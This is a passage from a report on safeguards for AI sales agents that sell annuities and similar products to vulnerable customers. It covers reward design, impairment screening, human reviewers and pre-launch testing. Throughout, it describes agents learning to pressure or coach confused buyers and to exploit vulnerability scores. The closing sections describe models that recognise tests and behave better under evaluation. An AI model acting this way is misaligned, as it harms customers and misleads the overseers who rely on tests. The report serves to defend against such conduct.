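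These values are hard to measure for real customers. The result of a sale may take years to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Changes in interest rates can make a bad recommendation look good, or the reverse. Bridger and colleagues explain that even the FCA chose not to measure suitability when it evaluated its pension reforms, because the work would have been difficult and costly. Rewarding customer satisfaction instead would recreate the approval reward that taught chatbots to exploit gullible users.

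Scoring the agent on average dollars also fails to account for how badly the customer needs the money. Suppose the widow will either cash in everything after 18 months or keep the annuity for eight years and gain $6,000. On average, the exchange benefits her if the chance that she will need the money early is below about 51%. An agent scored this way would therefore recommend the exchange to someone with a 40% chance of needing care. Most people would find that reckless, because losing money she needs for care would hurt her more than $6,000 of extra interest would help. The deployer therefore has to give losses of essential money more weight than gains, and someone has to decide how much more.

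Outcome rewards are easier to use with simulated customers, because the deployer sets their circumstances and can calculate both values at once. The simulation would have to include customers whom the product would harm, a group the SalesLLM test largely left out. The agent would still face real customers whose needs are less clear than those of simulated ones.

### No training on sales at all

A deployer can also train its agent only to explain products accurately and answer questions well:

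$$R = \text{quality of the explanation}$$

The score doesn't change when the customer buys. In the example, the agent therefore gains nothing by pressuring the 200 customers, and sales stay at 1,000 instead of rising to 1,100. The deployer gives up 9% of its possible sales, all of which would have come from pressure. In practice it would probably lose some honest sales too, because an agent rewarded for sales also learns useful skills, such as finding out what the customer wants.

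Not rewarding the agent for sales doesn't guarantee restraint, since the persuasive chatbots in the eBook experiment had no sales training from the researchers, only instructions to persuade. Managers can also reintroduce the sales reward if they choose between sets of instructions, or between vendors, by their conversion rates. The quality score also needs careful design, because an agent that isn't rewarded for sales might not mention a product the customer needs.

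The closest human precedent is the British ban on commission for investment advice. It was part of the Retail Distribution Review, a set of reforms that mostly took effect at the end of 2012. According to Money Management, a 2014 review found that advisers had become less biased toward particular products, sales of high-commission products had fallen, and product prices were lower. This supports the view that pay affects what sellers recommend. The ban didn't cover direct sales without advice, as the German consumer federation vzbv (2017) notes, so a similar ban wouldn't affect an AI agent that sold directly without advising.

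For a product like an annuity, the safest choices seem to be an independent gate with equal rewards, or not training the agent on sales. Neither depends on catching mis-sales after they happen. Group limits are useful alongside a gate because they can reveal that it is letting the wrong people through. Penalties and delayed rewards are much weaker on their own, since both fail when nobody notices the harm. For groceries, where a bad sale costs little and the customer can usually return the product, a sales reward with rules and a penalty may be enough.

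### Should an AI agent owe the customer loyalty?

A deployer is free to choose any of the seven objectives. Owens and Law would take away much of that freedom by giving AI agents the fiduciary duties that human agents have. They point out that the law has long required people who act for others to be loyal to them. An estate agent can't represent both the buyer and the seller of a house, because one wants a low price and the other a high one. Owens and Law say that if companies claim their AI systems are too complex to be made loyal, that is an argument against deploying them.

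An obvious objection is that a seller's agent openly works for the seller. Owens and Law admit that it "might not be shocking" that Walmart's assistant, Sparky, serves Walmart. Their house example also weakens their case, because if Sparky owed full loyalty to shoppers while Walmart ran it to make money, it would be serving both sides of the sale.

A fiduciary duty fits a buyer's agent better, but even that agent needs the right reward. Long and colleagues scored their negotiating agents on the buyer's savings, but gave them no reward if the negotiation failed. An agent trained this way has no incentive to walk away from something the buyer shouldn't buy.

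Disclosure doesn't fully answer the concern. In the eBook experiment, warnings and "Sponsored" labels had little clear effect on what people chose. A customer with memory loss who is told at the start of a call that the agent works for the seller may forget it by the end. For agents that work for sellers, the best-interest standard that already covers annuities and investments seems more workable than a full fiduciary duty.

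Opponents of strict duties also warn that such duties can make advice too expensive for ordinary people. The British reforms offer some support for this. The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found that the average advised customer had more than £150,000 under advice. Among adults with at least £10,000 to invest, 54% had received no formal support in the previous year. *The retail distribution review*, an academic assessment, concludes that the reforms reduced commission bias but failed many consumers.

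But those figures don't show that the commission ban caused the gap. The FCA's first review found little evidence of a gap, according to Investment Week. When the FCA asked people why they hadn't sought full advice, 67% said they didn't think they needed it, which was the most common answer. The number of adults taking advice also rose from 3.1 million in 2017 to 4.1 million in 2020, years after the ban began.

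The pension ban gives clearer evidence about prices. The FCA expected fees to fall by £2,500 to £3,500 for people who transferred. Instead, Bridger and colleagues report that the average fee for people advised to transfer rose from about £6,900 just before the ban to £7,100 two years later, although it fell after adjusting for inflation. People advised not to transfer paid more than before, because many had previously paid nothing. But the same reforms introduced a shorter form of advice, which many customers received free.

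The cost argument is probably weaker for AI than for human advisers. Manzoor and colleagues spent only $150 on training and running the model for their call-ending agent. Providing advice costs much more than the software alone, because someone has to check the advice and pay for mistakes. The rising cost of professional insurance, for example, was one reason firms stopped advising on pension transfers. Even so, an AI agent that served customers well might be cheap enough for people who could never afford a human adviser. Low cost alone may not persuade them to use it, since the FCA found that only 1.3% of British adults had used automated advice in the year before its 2020 report.

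## Recognizing a vulnerable customer and slowing or stopping the sale

A better reward makes an agent less likely to pressure a customer, and an independent gate blocks many unsuitable products. Neither helps much when a customer becomes confused halfway through a call or agrees to something she will forget by evening. The deployer also needs to notice these problems during the conversation and respond in proportion to how sure it is.

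### Five sources of warning

| Source | What it can reveal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer says | Bereavement, debt, poor hearing, a diagnosis | People who don't know they are impaired can't report it |
| Signs in speech | Repeated questions, lost threads, contradictions | Poor hearing, tiredness or a bad line can cause the same signs |
| Account history | Missed payments, a run of purchases, the same question on every call | Each sign is weak alone, and new customers have no history |
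| An explanation in her own words | Whether she understands this product now | She may understand today and forget tomorrow |
| Age | The average risk in her age group | It is a poor guide to any one person |

Asking customers whether they need help is always worthwhile, since many will mention a hearing problem or a recent death. But only about 8% of older Americans with mild cognitive impairment have a diagnosis to mention, according to *Listening for Alzheimer's clues*.

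The customer's own explanation is the most useful of the five, because it tests whether she understands the sale, not whether she is ill. Nurses and doctors use the same method, called teach-back, to check that patients understand their instructions. Most people say yes when asked "Do you understand the charges?", so a better question is "If you needed this money next year, what would happen?" A customer who can't answer shouldn't buy yet. The cause could be dementia, a bad line or a poor explanation, and the deployer doesn't have to find out which. As with the suitability questions, a separate system should ask the question, and ask it again a few days later.

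### How well software detects impairment from speech

*Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* (Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood, 2025) reviewed 54 studies. On average, speech analysis detected mild cognitive impairment in 80% of people who had it and ruled it out in 77% of people who didn't. Many of the studies had only a few dozen participants, and only four tested people remotely. Participants mostly did set tasks, such as describing a picture or retelling a story, which don't come up in a sales call.

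*PROCESS-2* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conditions by recording 400 British people on their own devices. Half of them had dementia or mild impairment. On a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the best models scored 0.85 with transcripts that people had checked and 0.80 with automatic transcripts, which got at least 40% of the words wrong. In a harder test, a model sorted 80 people into those with dementia, mild impairment or neither. It labelled 10 of the 40 healthy people as impaired and 8 of the 40 impaired people as healthy.

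These systems can do much worse with unfamiliar recordings. In *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* (2026), Lu, Liu and colleagues trained models on three of four collections of English and Mandarin speech and tested them on the one left out. Their strongest standard model was almost perfect on one collection and close to guessing on the only one that included free conversation. For 59 of 70 speech features, the link with impairment reversed between collections. For example, impaired speakers were silent for more of the recording in three collections but for less of it in the fourth. A rule such as "long pauses mean confusion" is therefore unsafe.

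Cleaning up the sound may not help, because *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (2026) found that models trained on enhanced recordings often did better on similar recordings but worse on others. The people in the test collections are also unusually easy to classify. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026) points out that real callers include many with depression, poor hearing, low literacy or several languages, and that the standard collections may not reflect them. A screen could wrongly flag many of these callers.

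### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 10,000 people call and 500 of them, or 5%, are impaired. *Enhancing dementia and cognitive decline detection with large language models* reports about the same rate of dementia among older Europeans. The screen catches 80% of the impaired callers and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Impaired | Not impaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
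| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 30% of the flagged callers are impaired, because there are so many more unimpaired callers that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. A 10% error rate is also optimistic. At the 23% that Jafari and colleagues found, the screen would flag 2,585 people, of whom about 15% would be impaired.

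A second check raises the share of flagged callers who are impaired. If all 1,350 flagged callers explain the product in their own words, and 80% of the impaired callers and 10% of the others fail, 415 people remain flagged, of whom 320, or 77%, are impaired. But the number of impaired callers missed rises to 180, up from 100 with the first check alone. The real result would probably be worse, because someone who is hard of hearing may fail both checks.

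Sending a written summary to the 950 people who didn't need one does no harm, so everyone flagged can have it. Phoning the relatives of 950 healthy people would be unacceptable, so that response needs confirmation that the flag is right. The 100 missed callers are a reason to give low-burden protections, such as the summary, to everyone considering a product that could do serious harm, flagged or not.

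### A detector also shows whom to press

An agent that is rewarded for sales and can see a vulnerability score has an incentive to use it to choose whom to pressure, even if the deployer built the detector to protect people. Suppose that the impaired callers respond to pressure like the 200 customers in the earlier example, and the others like the 9,800. Honest selling to the 1,350 flagged callers closes 135 sales. Pressure closes 297, with 240 to impaired callers and 57 to the rest. Pressure closes more sales than honest selling when more than 7.4% of callers are easy to pressure, and among flagged callers the share is 30%.

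The answer is to separate the signal from the seller:

1. The detector works on a copy of the call, in a system that the sales team can't search.
2. Its result goes only to a safeguard, which can block an order, send a letter or bring in a person.
3. The deployer keeps the result out of the customer record, the agent's instructions and the agent's training data.
4. Whoever chooses between versions of the agent doesn't see it either.

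The safeguard can still reveal to the agent which customers are flagged if it instructs the agent to slow down only with them. It is better to have the agent speak plainly to everyone and to place any block on a sale in the ordering system, outside the conversation.

It is harder to keep blocked sales from distorting the agent's training. If a blocked sale scores zero, the agent may learn to avoid whatever triggers the block, for example by not asking open questions that would reveal a customer's confusion. If the deployer instead leaves blocked calls out of the training data, the only impaired customers left in it are those the detector missed, and the agent may learn to pressure them. This is another reason not to train an agent on sales of high-risk products at all.

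In March 2026 Britain's FCA and Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, asked firms to share information about vulnerability throughout the distribution chain, according to Dunne (2026), in *Share data to support vulnerable consumers*. The aim is to support the customer. A joint statement by the FCA and ICO (2026) gives the example of a firm that built a vulnerability score from chats and transactions and used it to adjust customers' support. A deployer can serve that aim by sharing the information with the staff and systems that provide support and keeping it from the sales agent, which earns a reward for selling.

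### The seller can read the same signs

Separation removes a ready-made score, but the agent still takes part in the conversation. *Task-Centric Multimodal Learning for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (2026) reports that models can detect early impairment from short, casual exchanges with Amazon's Alexa. *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening* describes a model that needed only a minute of natural speech. Without identifying dementia, an agent trained on sales would only have to learn which ways of talking suggest that a customer will agree easily, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to use a favourite colour.

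Hiding the customer's voice from the agent wouldn't solve this. In Pahar and colleagues' tests, the best score from sound alone was 0.70, compared with 0.85 from transcripts, so the words contain more of the signal than the voice. A deployer could also delete hesitations and repetitions from the text, but the agent would then be worse at helping someone who repeats herself. Subtler signs would also remain, such as the higher proportion of pronouns that Lu and colleagues found among impaired speakers in all four collections. The deployer therefore can't assume that separation has stopped the agent from treating confused customers differently, and has to test whether it does.

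### Privacy, age and the right to decide

Someone who calls about an annuity doesn't expect to have their voice checked for signs of dementia. Under UK data protection law, a suspicion of dementia drawn from a person's voice would probably count as health data, which has extra protection. But the FCA and ICO say the law doesn't stop firms from using personal information where this is appropriate and necessary to protect people. Firms must limit and secure the data, with further safeguards for profiling, according to MLex's *UK finance, privacy watchdogs outline rules for sharing data on vulnerable customers* (2026).

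The Chartered Insurance Institute (CII), a British professional body, thinks many firms are too cautious about sharing data about customers' vulnerability. It argues that they don't always need explicit consent and can sometimes rely on legitimate interest or substantial public interest (Thomas, 2025, *CII addressing 'widespread misconceptions' on customer vulnerability and GDPR*). When staff suspect domestic abuse during a call, the CII's 2026 guide says the firm should record the signs of risk, the protective purpose and why it couldn't ask for consent, then inform the customer once it is safe, according to Health & Protection. A deployer could keep a similar record for suspected memory loss. None of this would justify using the same data to choose sales leads.

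The simplest way to reduce the privacy problem is to record what the customer needs rather than what might be wrong with her. A note such as "Send everything in writing and allow a week" is enough to protect her, and it does much less damage than a note about her condition if it is mistaken or leaks.

Age limits would be unfair to many capable older people and can break the law. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts when lenders can turn people down because of their age. British equality law gives financial firms more freedom to treat customers differently by age, but a firm that uses age to assess risk must base the assessment on relevant information from a source it can reasonably rely on.

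In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 also requires people to assume that an adult can make her own decisions unless someone establishes that she can't. An unwise decision isn't enough to establish this, and others must take practical steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to. An alarm that is wrong 70% of the time falls far short of establishing incapacity, so it can justify giving a customer more help and more time, but not refusing the sale. The deployer can still refuse to sell her a product that doesn't suit her finances, because it would refuse anyone with the same finances.

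For most deployers, a speech screen is probably not worth having yet. It is unreliable in ordinary conversation, it creates sensitive data, and it could be used to target vulnerable customers. Deployers can avoid all three problems by giving every buyer of a high-risk product a written summary, time to decide, and a question to answer in their own words.

### Responses from light to heavy

| Response | Who should get it | What a false alarm costs |
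|---|---|---|
| Plainer, slower talk | Every customer | A slightly longer call |
| No closing on the first call | Everyone considering a high-risk product | A second call |
| Written summary | Everyone considering a high-risk product | Almost nothing |
| Cooling-off period | Everyone considering a high-risk product | A few days' delay |
| Call to a trusted contact | People about whom a reviewer has confirmed a concern | Loss of privacy, perhaps a family quarrel |
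| Temporary hold | People whom someone is probably exploiting | Loss of access to their own money |
| Transfer to a person | Anyone who fails a second check or asks for one | Staff time and a wait |

Transferring the customer to a human comes last because it ends the agent's part in the sale. In practice, it often has to happen earlier because a human should decide whether to call a relative or freeze money.

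Plain talk means giving one fact at a time and pausing for questions. Long replies like the AI's in the charity experiment are too much for someone who is struggling to follow. The written summary should fit on a page and begin with what the customer gives up.

A cooling-off period protects a forgetful customer only if the sale lapses when she does nothing. Insurance buyers often have a "free look" of 10 to 30 days in which they can cancel, but if the widow in the running case forgets the call, she won't cancel, and the sale stands. The deployer could instead wait a week and complete the sale only if she confirms that she still wants it. She should confirm with someone other than the sales agent, and the agent shouldn't contact her before then.

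Waiting often costs very little. A two-week delay would cost her about $29 in extra interest (0.75 percentage points on $100,000), while a mistaken exchange would cost her a surrender charge of about $7,000. Waiting could cost more if an offer really does expire or a repair is urgent, so a person should be able to shorten the wait.

Customers need time to decide even if they have been warned about pressure tactics. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 144 older adults in China different kinds of fraud training. Those who practised with a simulated scammer or victim became better at spotting the signs of a scam than those who only read about them, but the difference had disappeared by a later test.

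### Trusted contacts

A trusted contact is someone the customer has said the firm may call if it suspects exploitation or decline. FINRA Rule 4512 requires American brokers to make reasonable efforts to get a contact's name when they open an individual's account, but they may open the account without one. The contact can't trade or make decisions for the customer.

In a 2024 survey cited in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), only 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact. Among those who hadn't, 81% didn't recall being asked and 49% were willing to name one. If everyone who was willing did so, about two-thirds of investors would have a trusted contact. The best time to ask is at the start of the relationship, before anything has gone wrong.

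Relatives can offer only limited help. Deng and colleagues cite research in which older people were reluctant to accept help or hid information from their families, and families stepped in late. The contact may also be the person taking the customer's money, so a reviewer should tell them as little as possible and, unless there is a reason not to, ask the customer before calling. The sales agent shouldn't make the call or have the contact's details, because it could use them to find another buyer.

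### Temporary holds

FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets American brokers place temporary holds on payments and securities trades in the accounts of older or impaired customers. Its definition of exploitation includes taking control of someone's money through undue influence. A broker that places a hold must start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must also notify the trusted contact and everyone authorized to use the account, except anyone it suspects of the exploitation.

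The hold lasts up to 15 business days. The broker can add 10 if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a regulator, agency or court. The maximum is normally 55 business days, or about 11 weeks. In a 2020 survey of firms, about 53% had been unable to resolve a case within 25 business days.

In August 2026, FINRA proposed raising the limit to 145 business days. It also proposed a separate "speed bump" of up to 10 business days for suspected fraud against a customer of any age, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). The delay would give the firm time to talk to the customer away from whoever was pressuring her. Almazora (2026) reports in *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions* that the Senate passed a bill in November that would let mutual funds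 delay withdrawals in a similar way, and that industry groups urged the president to sign it.

Long holds have drawbacks. FINRA accepts that customers may miss investments, need the money urgently or resent the intrusion. Chris Iacovella, who leads an industry group, objected to "months-long freezes" for investors who had done nothing wrong.

These rules are also designed for threats from outside the firm. They allow a hold but don't require one, so they give little protection if the firm's own agent is pressuring the customer. A deployer rarely needs a hold to stop its own sale, because it can decline to complete it. The customer then keeps her money and can spend it elsewhere. A hold makes sense only when money is about to leave her account and someone is probably exploiting her.

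### Who may stop a sale

Software, any employee or the customer should be able to pause a sale, but only a person outside the sales team should be able to approve restarting it. FINRA's Rule 2165 similarly allows only supervisory, compliance or legal staff to place or end a hold. The law firm Moore & Van Allen notes that this excludes the person handling the account. FINRA has proposed also allowing specialists in fraud and the protection of older investors to do so.

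Reviewers' pay and promotion must not depend on sales. At Dean Witter, the manager who received the warnings about Mihara's account did nothing useful with them. Reviewers also shouldn't be paid per case, which rewards haste, or have a target for clearing the queue.

Review times vary by call, but if each review takes 40 minutes, including listening to the recording, phoning the customer and writing down the reasons, a reviewer can do nine in six hours of concentrated work. One reviewer would need 150 working days to review the 1,350 flagged callers, or about 46 to review the 415 who failed both checks. If only one in ten of those 415 wants to buy, reviewing just those customers would take about five days. It therefore makes sense to save human review for customers who are about to buy something risky. If cases still arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the sales should wait until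 they have been reviewed.

### Reviewers who agree with the machine

People who check a machine's work tend to accept its answers, even wrong ones, which researchers call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions from a supposed AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

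A sales reviewer faces the same temptation, especially if the agent has justified the purchase fluently. The deployer should have her listen to the customer and record her own opinion before she sees the agent's justification or any score. She should also be able to phone the customer, because a transcript may not show how confused someone was.

The deployer can test reviewers by slipping some known mis-sales into the queue and counting how many each reviewer stops. It can't judge them by how often they are right, because a reviewer who called every flagged caller in the example unimpaired would be right 70% of the time while missing all 400 people who needed help. If a reviewer stops 12 out of 20 known mis-sales, she is missing 40% of them, and the deployer should give her fewer cases or better training.

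### The widow's second call

In the running case, the agent explains the exchange and the widow agrees. The ordering system rejects the order because nobody can buy an annuity on the first call. She receives a one-page summary that begins, "If you need this money in the next eight years, you may have to pay to take it out."

A week later, a reviewer who earns nothing from the sale phones the widow. She doesn't remember the agent. When the reviewer asks what would happen if she needed the money for care next year, she says she would just take it out, as she can now. The reviewer explains the charge, but a few minutes later the widow gives the same answer. The reviewer ends the sale and records that the widow couldn't describe the charge, without mentioning dementia.

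Nobody needs to call the widow's daughter or place a hold, since no money has moved and the widow still has her old annuity. The reviewer might ask whether she would like to name her daughter as a trusted contact. The reviewer might also suggest that she mention her memory to her doctor, though some people would find that intrusive from an insurance company.

The deployer did not need a speech screen. If it had relied on one, it would have had a one in five chance of missing her, and the agent could have closed the sale that afternoon.

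## Testing the agent before it meets customers

A reviewer who phones the customer can stop a bad sale, but only after the agent has proposed it. Before launch, a deployer can use simulated customers to test whether the agent would propose such a sale, and nobody loses money if it does. Existing benchmarks are little help because SalesLLM scores how well an agent sells, not whether the customer should buy.

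The deployer should first test the agent with its other safeguards switched off. If the ordering system blocks every annuity sale on a first call, an agent that pressures confused customers will look as safe as one that doesn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar reason for testing models without the safeguards used in deployment.

### Matched conversations

In a matched test, two simulated customers have the same finances and needs and hear about the same product, but only one shows signs of vulnerability. For example, one caller asks clear questions about exchanging her annuity, while the other asks about the interest rate three times and mentions her husband's funeral. Both may need their money within two years, so the agent should sell to neither. In other pairs, the exchange suits both callers, which tests whether the agent turns people away just because they sound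 old or hesitant.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Mis-sales | Orders that the suitability procedure forbids |
| Pressure | Deadlines, repeated requests after a refusal, discouraging outside advice |
| Omitted facts | Missing items from a fixed list, such as the surrender charge and the option of doing nothing |
| Price | The final price, including fees and extras |

The agent may treat the two callers differently if this protects the vulnerable one, for example by speaking more slowly to her. Reviewers might see pressure just because they expect it, so the deployer can have some of them compare the agent's messages without seeing what the customers said.

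Within each pair, only one sign of vulnerability should differ, such as debt, bereavement or poor hearing. Some pairs should instead differ in a detail that looks harmless, like the favourite colour that Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to use. Testing each of the 47 features in *SalesLoop*'s records at the usual 5% significance level would produce about two false alarms by chance, so the deployer should repeat any suspicious result with new conversations.

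### Calls that should end without a sale

The next set consists entirely of customers who shouldn't buy. One can't afford the product, another already has it, and a third replaced her annuity last year. Some should be eager to buy, since an agent can mis-sell without pressuring anyone.

These cases are easy to score, because any completed order is a mis-sale and software can count orders. They also reveal coaching, because the deployer wrote the customer's circumstances and can compare them with the answers that the agent recorded. If the customer in the script may need her money next year, but the agent records that she won't need it for ten years, the agent has probably led her to that answer.

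An agent that refused every customer would pass this test, so the deployer also needs cases in which a willing customer should get the product.

### Repeated contacts

Harm from replacements builds up over years, so some tests should follow one simulated customer through many contacts, with her records carried over each time. Suppose an agent persuades the widow to exchange her annuity again after four years and after eight, each time for one with the same interest rate and some new feature. Over 12 years, the deployer collects $21,000 in commission. Under the earlier figures, she gains $9,000 in extra interest but pays $8,000 in surrender charges. If she had exchanged once and stayed, she would have kept all $9,000 and been free to leave after eight years.

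The test should add up commissions, charges and replacements for each customer. It should also record how often the agent contacts someone who has already said no.

### How many conversations to check

If a share *r* of conversations contain a fault, a random sample of *n* has at least a 95% chance of including one when

$$1-(1-r)^n \ge 0.95$$

In the example of 10,000 customers, the agent that pressed only the 200 made mis-sales in 1.2% of contacts. The formula gives 249, so a random sample of about 250 transcripts very likely includes at least one mis-sale. But the reviewer has to recognize it, and could mistake even three mis-sales, the average for such a sample, for isolated errors. The reviewer would also learn very little about the group at risk from this sample.

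| Sample | Members of the targeted group, on average | Rate in that group that a clean result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 250 random transcripts | 5 | Above 45% |
| 500 random transcripts | 10 | Above 26% |
| 10,000 random transcripts | 200 | Above 1.5% |
| 299 transcripts from the group | 299 | Above 1% |

The last column gives results at 95% confidence and assumes that reviewers catch every case of mis-selling. Ten transcripts from the group would probably expose this agent, since it mis-sells to 60% of the group. If an agent mis-sold to only 5% of the group, ten transcripts would contain no mis-selling about 60% of the time.

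Sampling by group solves this problem with little effort. Before launch, the deployer chooses the simulated customers, so it can run 299 conversations with each group. It can also select past calls in which the customer repeated questions or had recently been bereaved. The conversations need to differ, because running one script ten times reveals much less than running ten different scripts.

### Why the reviewer needs the customer's facts

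A reviewer can read the right conversations and still misjudge them if she knows nothing about the customer. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48 general questions about money and health. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without a profile and then for particular users. GPT-5's average scores were:

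| User | Financial advice | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 5.04 | 5.08 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.76 | 5.36 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.90 | 4.54 |
| High vulnerability | 3.22 | 3.03 |

The other two models' scores also fell by about two points for highly vulnerable users, on a scale where 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. One answer about weight loss recommended regular weighing and eating less. This is ordinary advice for most people, but it is dangerous for the 17-year-old in one profile, who was recovering from anorexia.

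In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues included as many as five facts about the user in the question. For highly vulnerable users asking GPT-5 about money, the gap between ratings from judges with and without the user's full profile shrank from 1.86 points to 0.75. So the models gave somewhat safer advice when they knew more about the user, but a judge still needed the full profile to see some of the risk.

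The size of the drop is uncertain. The instructions let the judge score highly vulnerable users a point lower and users with strong resources a point higher, which may have produced part of the result. Kempermann and colleagues also didn't check the ratings against human experts. Even so, anyone reviewing a sales agent's test calls should have each customer's full profile.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

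Simulated customers make large tests affordable, but they are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing customers of an airline or a shop in the same 165 tasks. The customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Customers played by GPT-4o were polite in 49% of their messages, compared with 15% for people, and almost never sent short messages. When the researchers wrote a prompt to correct such differences, one simulator's score for overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

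*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers match real ones less closely for some groups than for others. The agent in the study completed 50.6% of shopping tasks with real speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% with real speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Results with simulated customers differed from these by an average of 11.7 percentage points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Among people aged 55 or over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with SAE speakers and 33.4% with AAVE speakers, though only 22 people were in the older AAVE group. Older SAE speakers did no worse than younger ones, so age alone doesn't explain the difference.

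Seshadri and colleagues also examined failed conversations. Customers caused 62% of the failures when they were real people, but 40% when a model played them. Real people misunderstand instructions and leave things out, and a test of how an agent treats vulnerable customers needs to include many such mistakes.

Simulated customers imitate real ones more accurately on simpler questions. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, built a simulated twin of each of 40 people who had shopped with Amazon's assistant. The twins closely matched people's decisions on whether to buy, but only about 2% chose the same product. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, scored 12 models on how well they reproduced known findings about people's security and privacy behaviour. All averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100,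 and newer and larger models were not reliably better.

### Simulating a customer with dementia

Dementia is especially hard to simulate because language models tend to return to fluent, polite speech. In *DemMA* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinical experts rated the fidelity of simulated patients from 0 to 5. A model given only a patient's background scored 1.8, and adding a description of the symptoms raised this to 2.2. A model trained on invented dementia conversations that dementia experts had checked scored 3.7.

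*Beyond Prompt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's internal activity instead. The method pushes the model toward an impairment, such as poor memory, at randomly chosen words as it writes. Pushing at a larger share of the words makes the impairment more severe. This gives a tester finer control than a prompt does, but the share doesn't correspond directly to a score on a clinical test.

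In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 32 conversations with simulated patients, some of them disoriented or unable to give a clear history. The physicians found the patients plausible and consistent with their assigned conditions.

But all three studies assess how the simulated patient talks, not how readily a real person with dementia would agree to buy something. A deployer can avoid guessing by making its simulated customer agree to everything. The test then measures what the agent does with someone who can't protect herself. It may overestimate how many real customers would buy, but in a safety test that is better than underestimating.

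### Actors, mystery shoppers, past calls and volunteers

| Method | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained actors | Natural hesitation, interruption and tone of voice | Expensive, and hard to cover many kinds of impairment |
| Mystery shopping | Tests the agent through its ordinary sales channel | Needs a working service and produces few cases |
| Replaying past calls | Real customers' words | Usually tests only the next reply |
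| Older volunteers | Shows whether real people understand the offer | Slow, and likely to exclude the most impaired |

Actors are the best check on the simulations. The deployer can give actors the same scripts and see whether the agent behaves as it did with simulated customers. Zhang and colleagues consider actors too expensive to represent the full variety of cognitive impairment, but a few dozen calls are enough to expose a badly misleading simulation. The deployer can also run a small closed pilot with mystery shoppers, who are testers posing as customers, and cancel their orders afterwards.

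OpenAI tests new models by replaying past conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the new model write another. In the GPT-5.4 study described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, this method correctly predicted whether a type of bad behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts. Those figures cover only behaviour whose rate changed by at least half. Replay would catch a sales agent giving a false deadline in its next message, but not one calling a customer every day for two weeks. A new deployer has no past calls to replay, and OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't get real conversations for privacy reasons. An inspector may therefore have to run the replay on the deployer's own systems.

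Trials with older volunteers should start only after the agent has passed the other tests. An ethics committee should approve the trial, the purchases should be imaginary, and participants should be able to stop at any time. The researchers should call back a few days later to see what each person remembers and correct anything false the agent said. People with more advanced dementia may be unable to consent, so even a good trial will provide the least evidence about some of the people at greatest risk.

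### Agents that recognize a test

A clean test result means less if the agent behaves better when it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models studied partly revealed whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports that telling models about an evaluation made three kinds of behaviour look safer.

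The evidence is mixed on how much a model's thoughts about being tested affect its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which adding or removing these thoughts changed how often a model acted covertly. It also cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which similar changes had little or no effect on the models' answers.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and found that the model often recognized when it was being tested. Apollo concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned, as Transformer reported.

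A sales agent might behave differently in a test without recognising that it is being tested. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Given one real and one simulated message, a classifier could pick out the simulated one about 88% of the time, and better prompts for the simulator barely lowered that rate. An agent trained on real sales could learn to pressure customers who write short, muddled messages, but it would still treat long-winded simulated customers well.

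The deployer should therefore write test messages with the length and spelling of real ones and run the tests on the same systems as live calls. It can also borrow a check from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations and in real use. A much higher rate in the evaluations suggests that the tests look artificial. A low rate is only weak evidence that they look real, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

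### Judge models that miss subtle pressure

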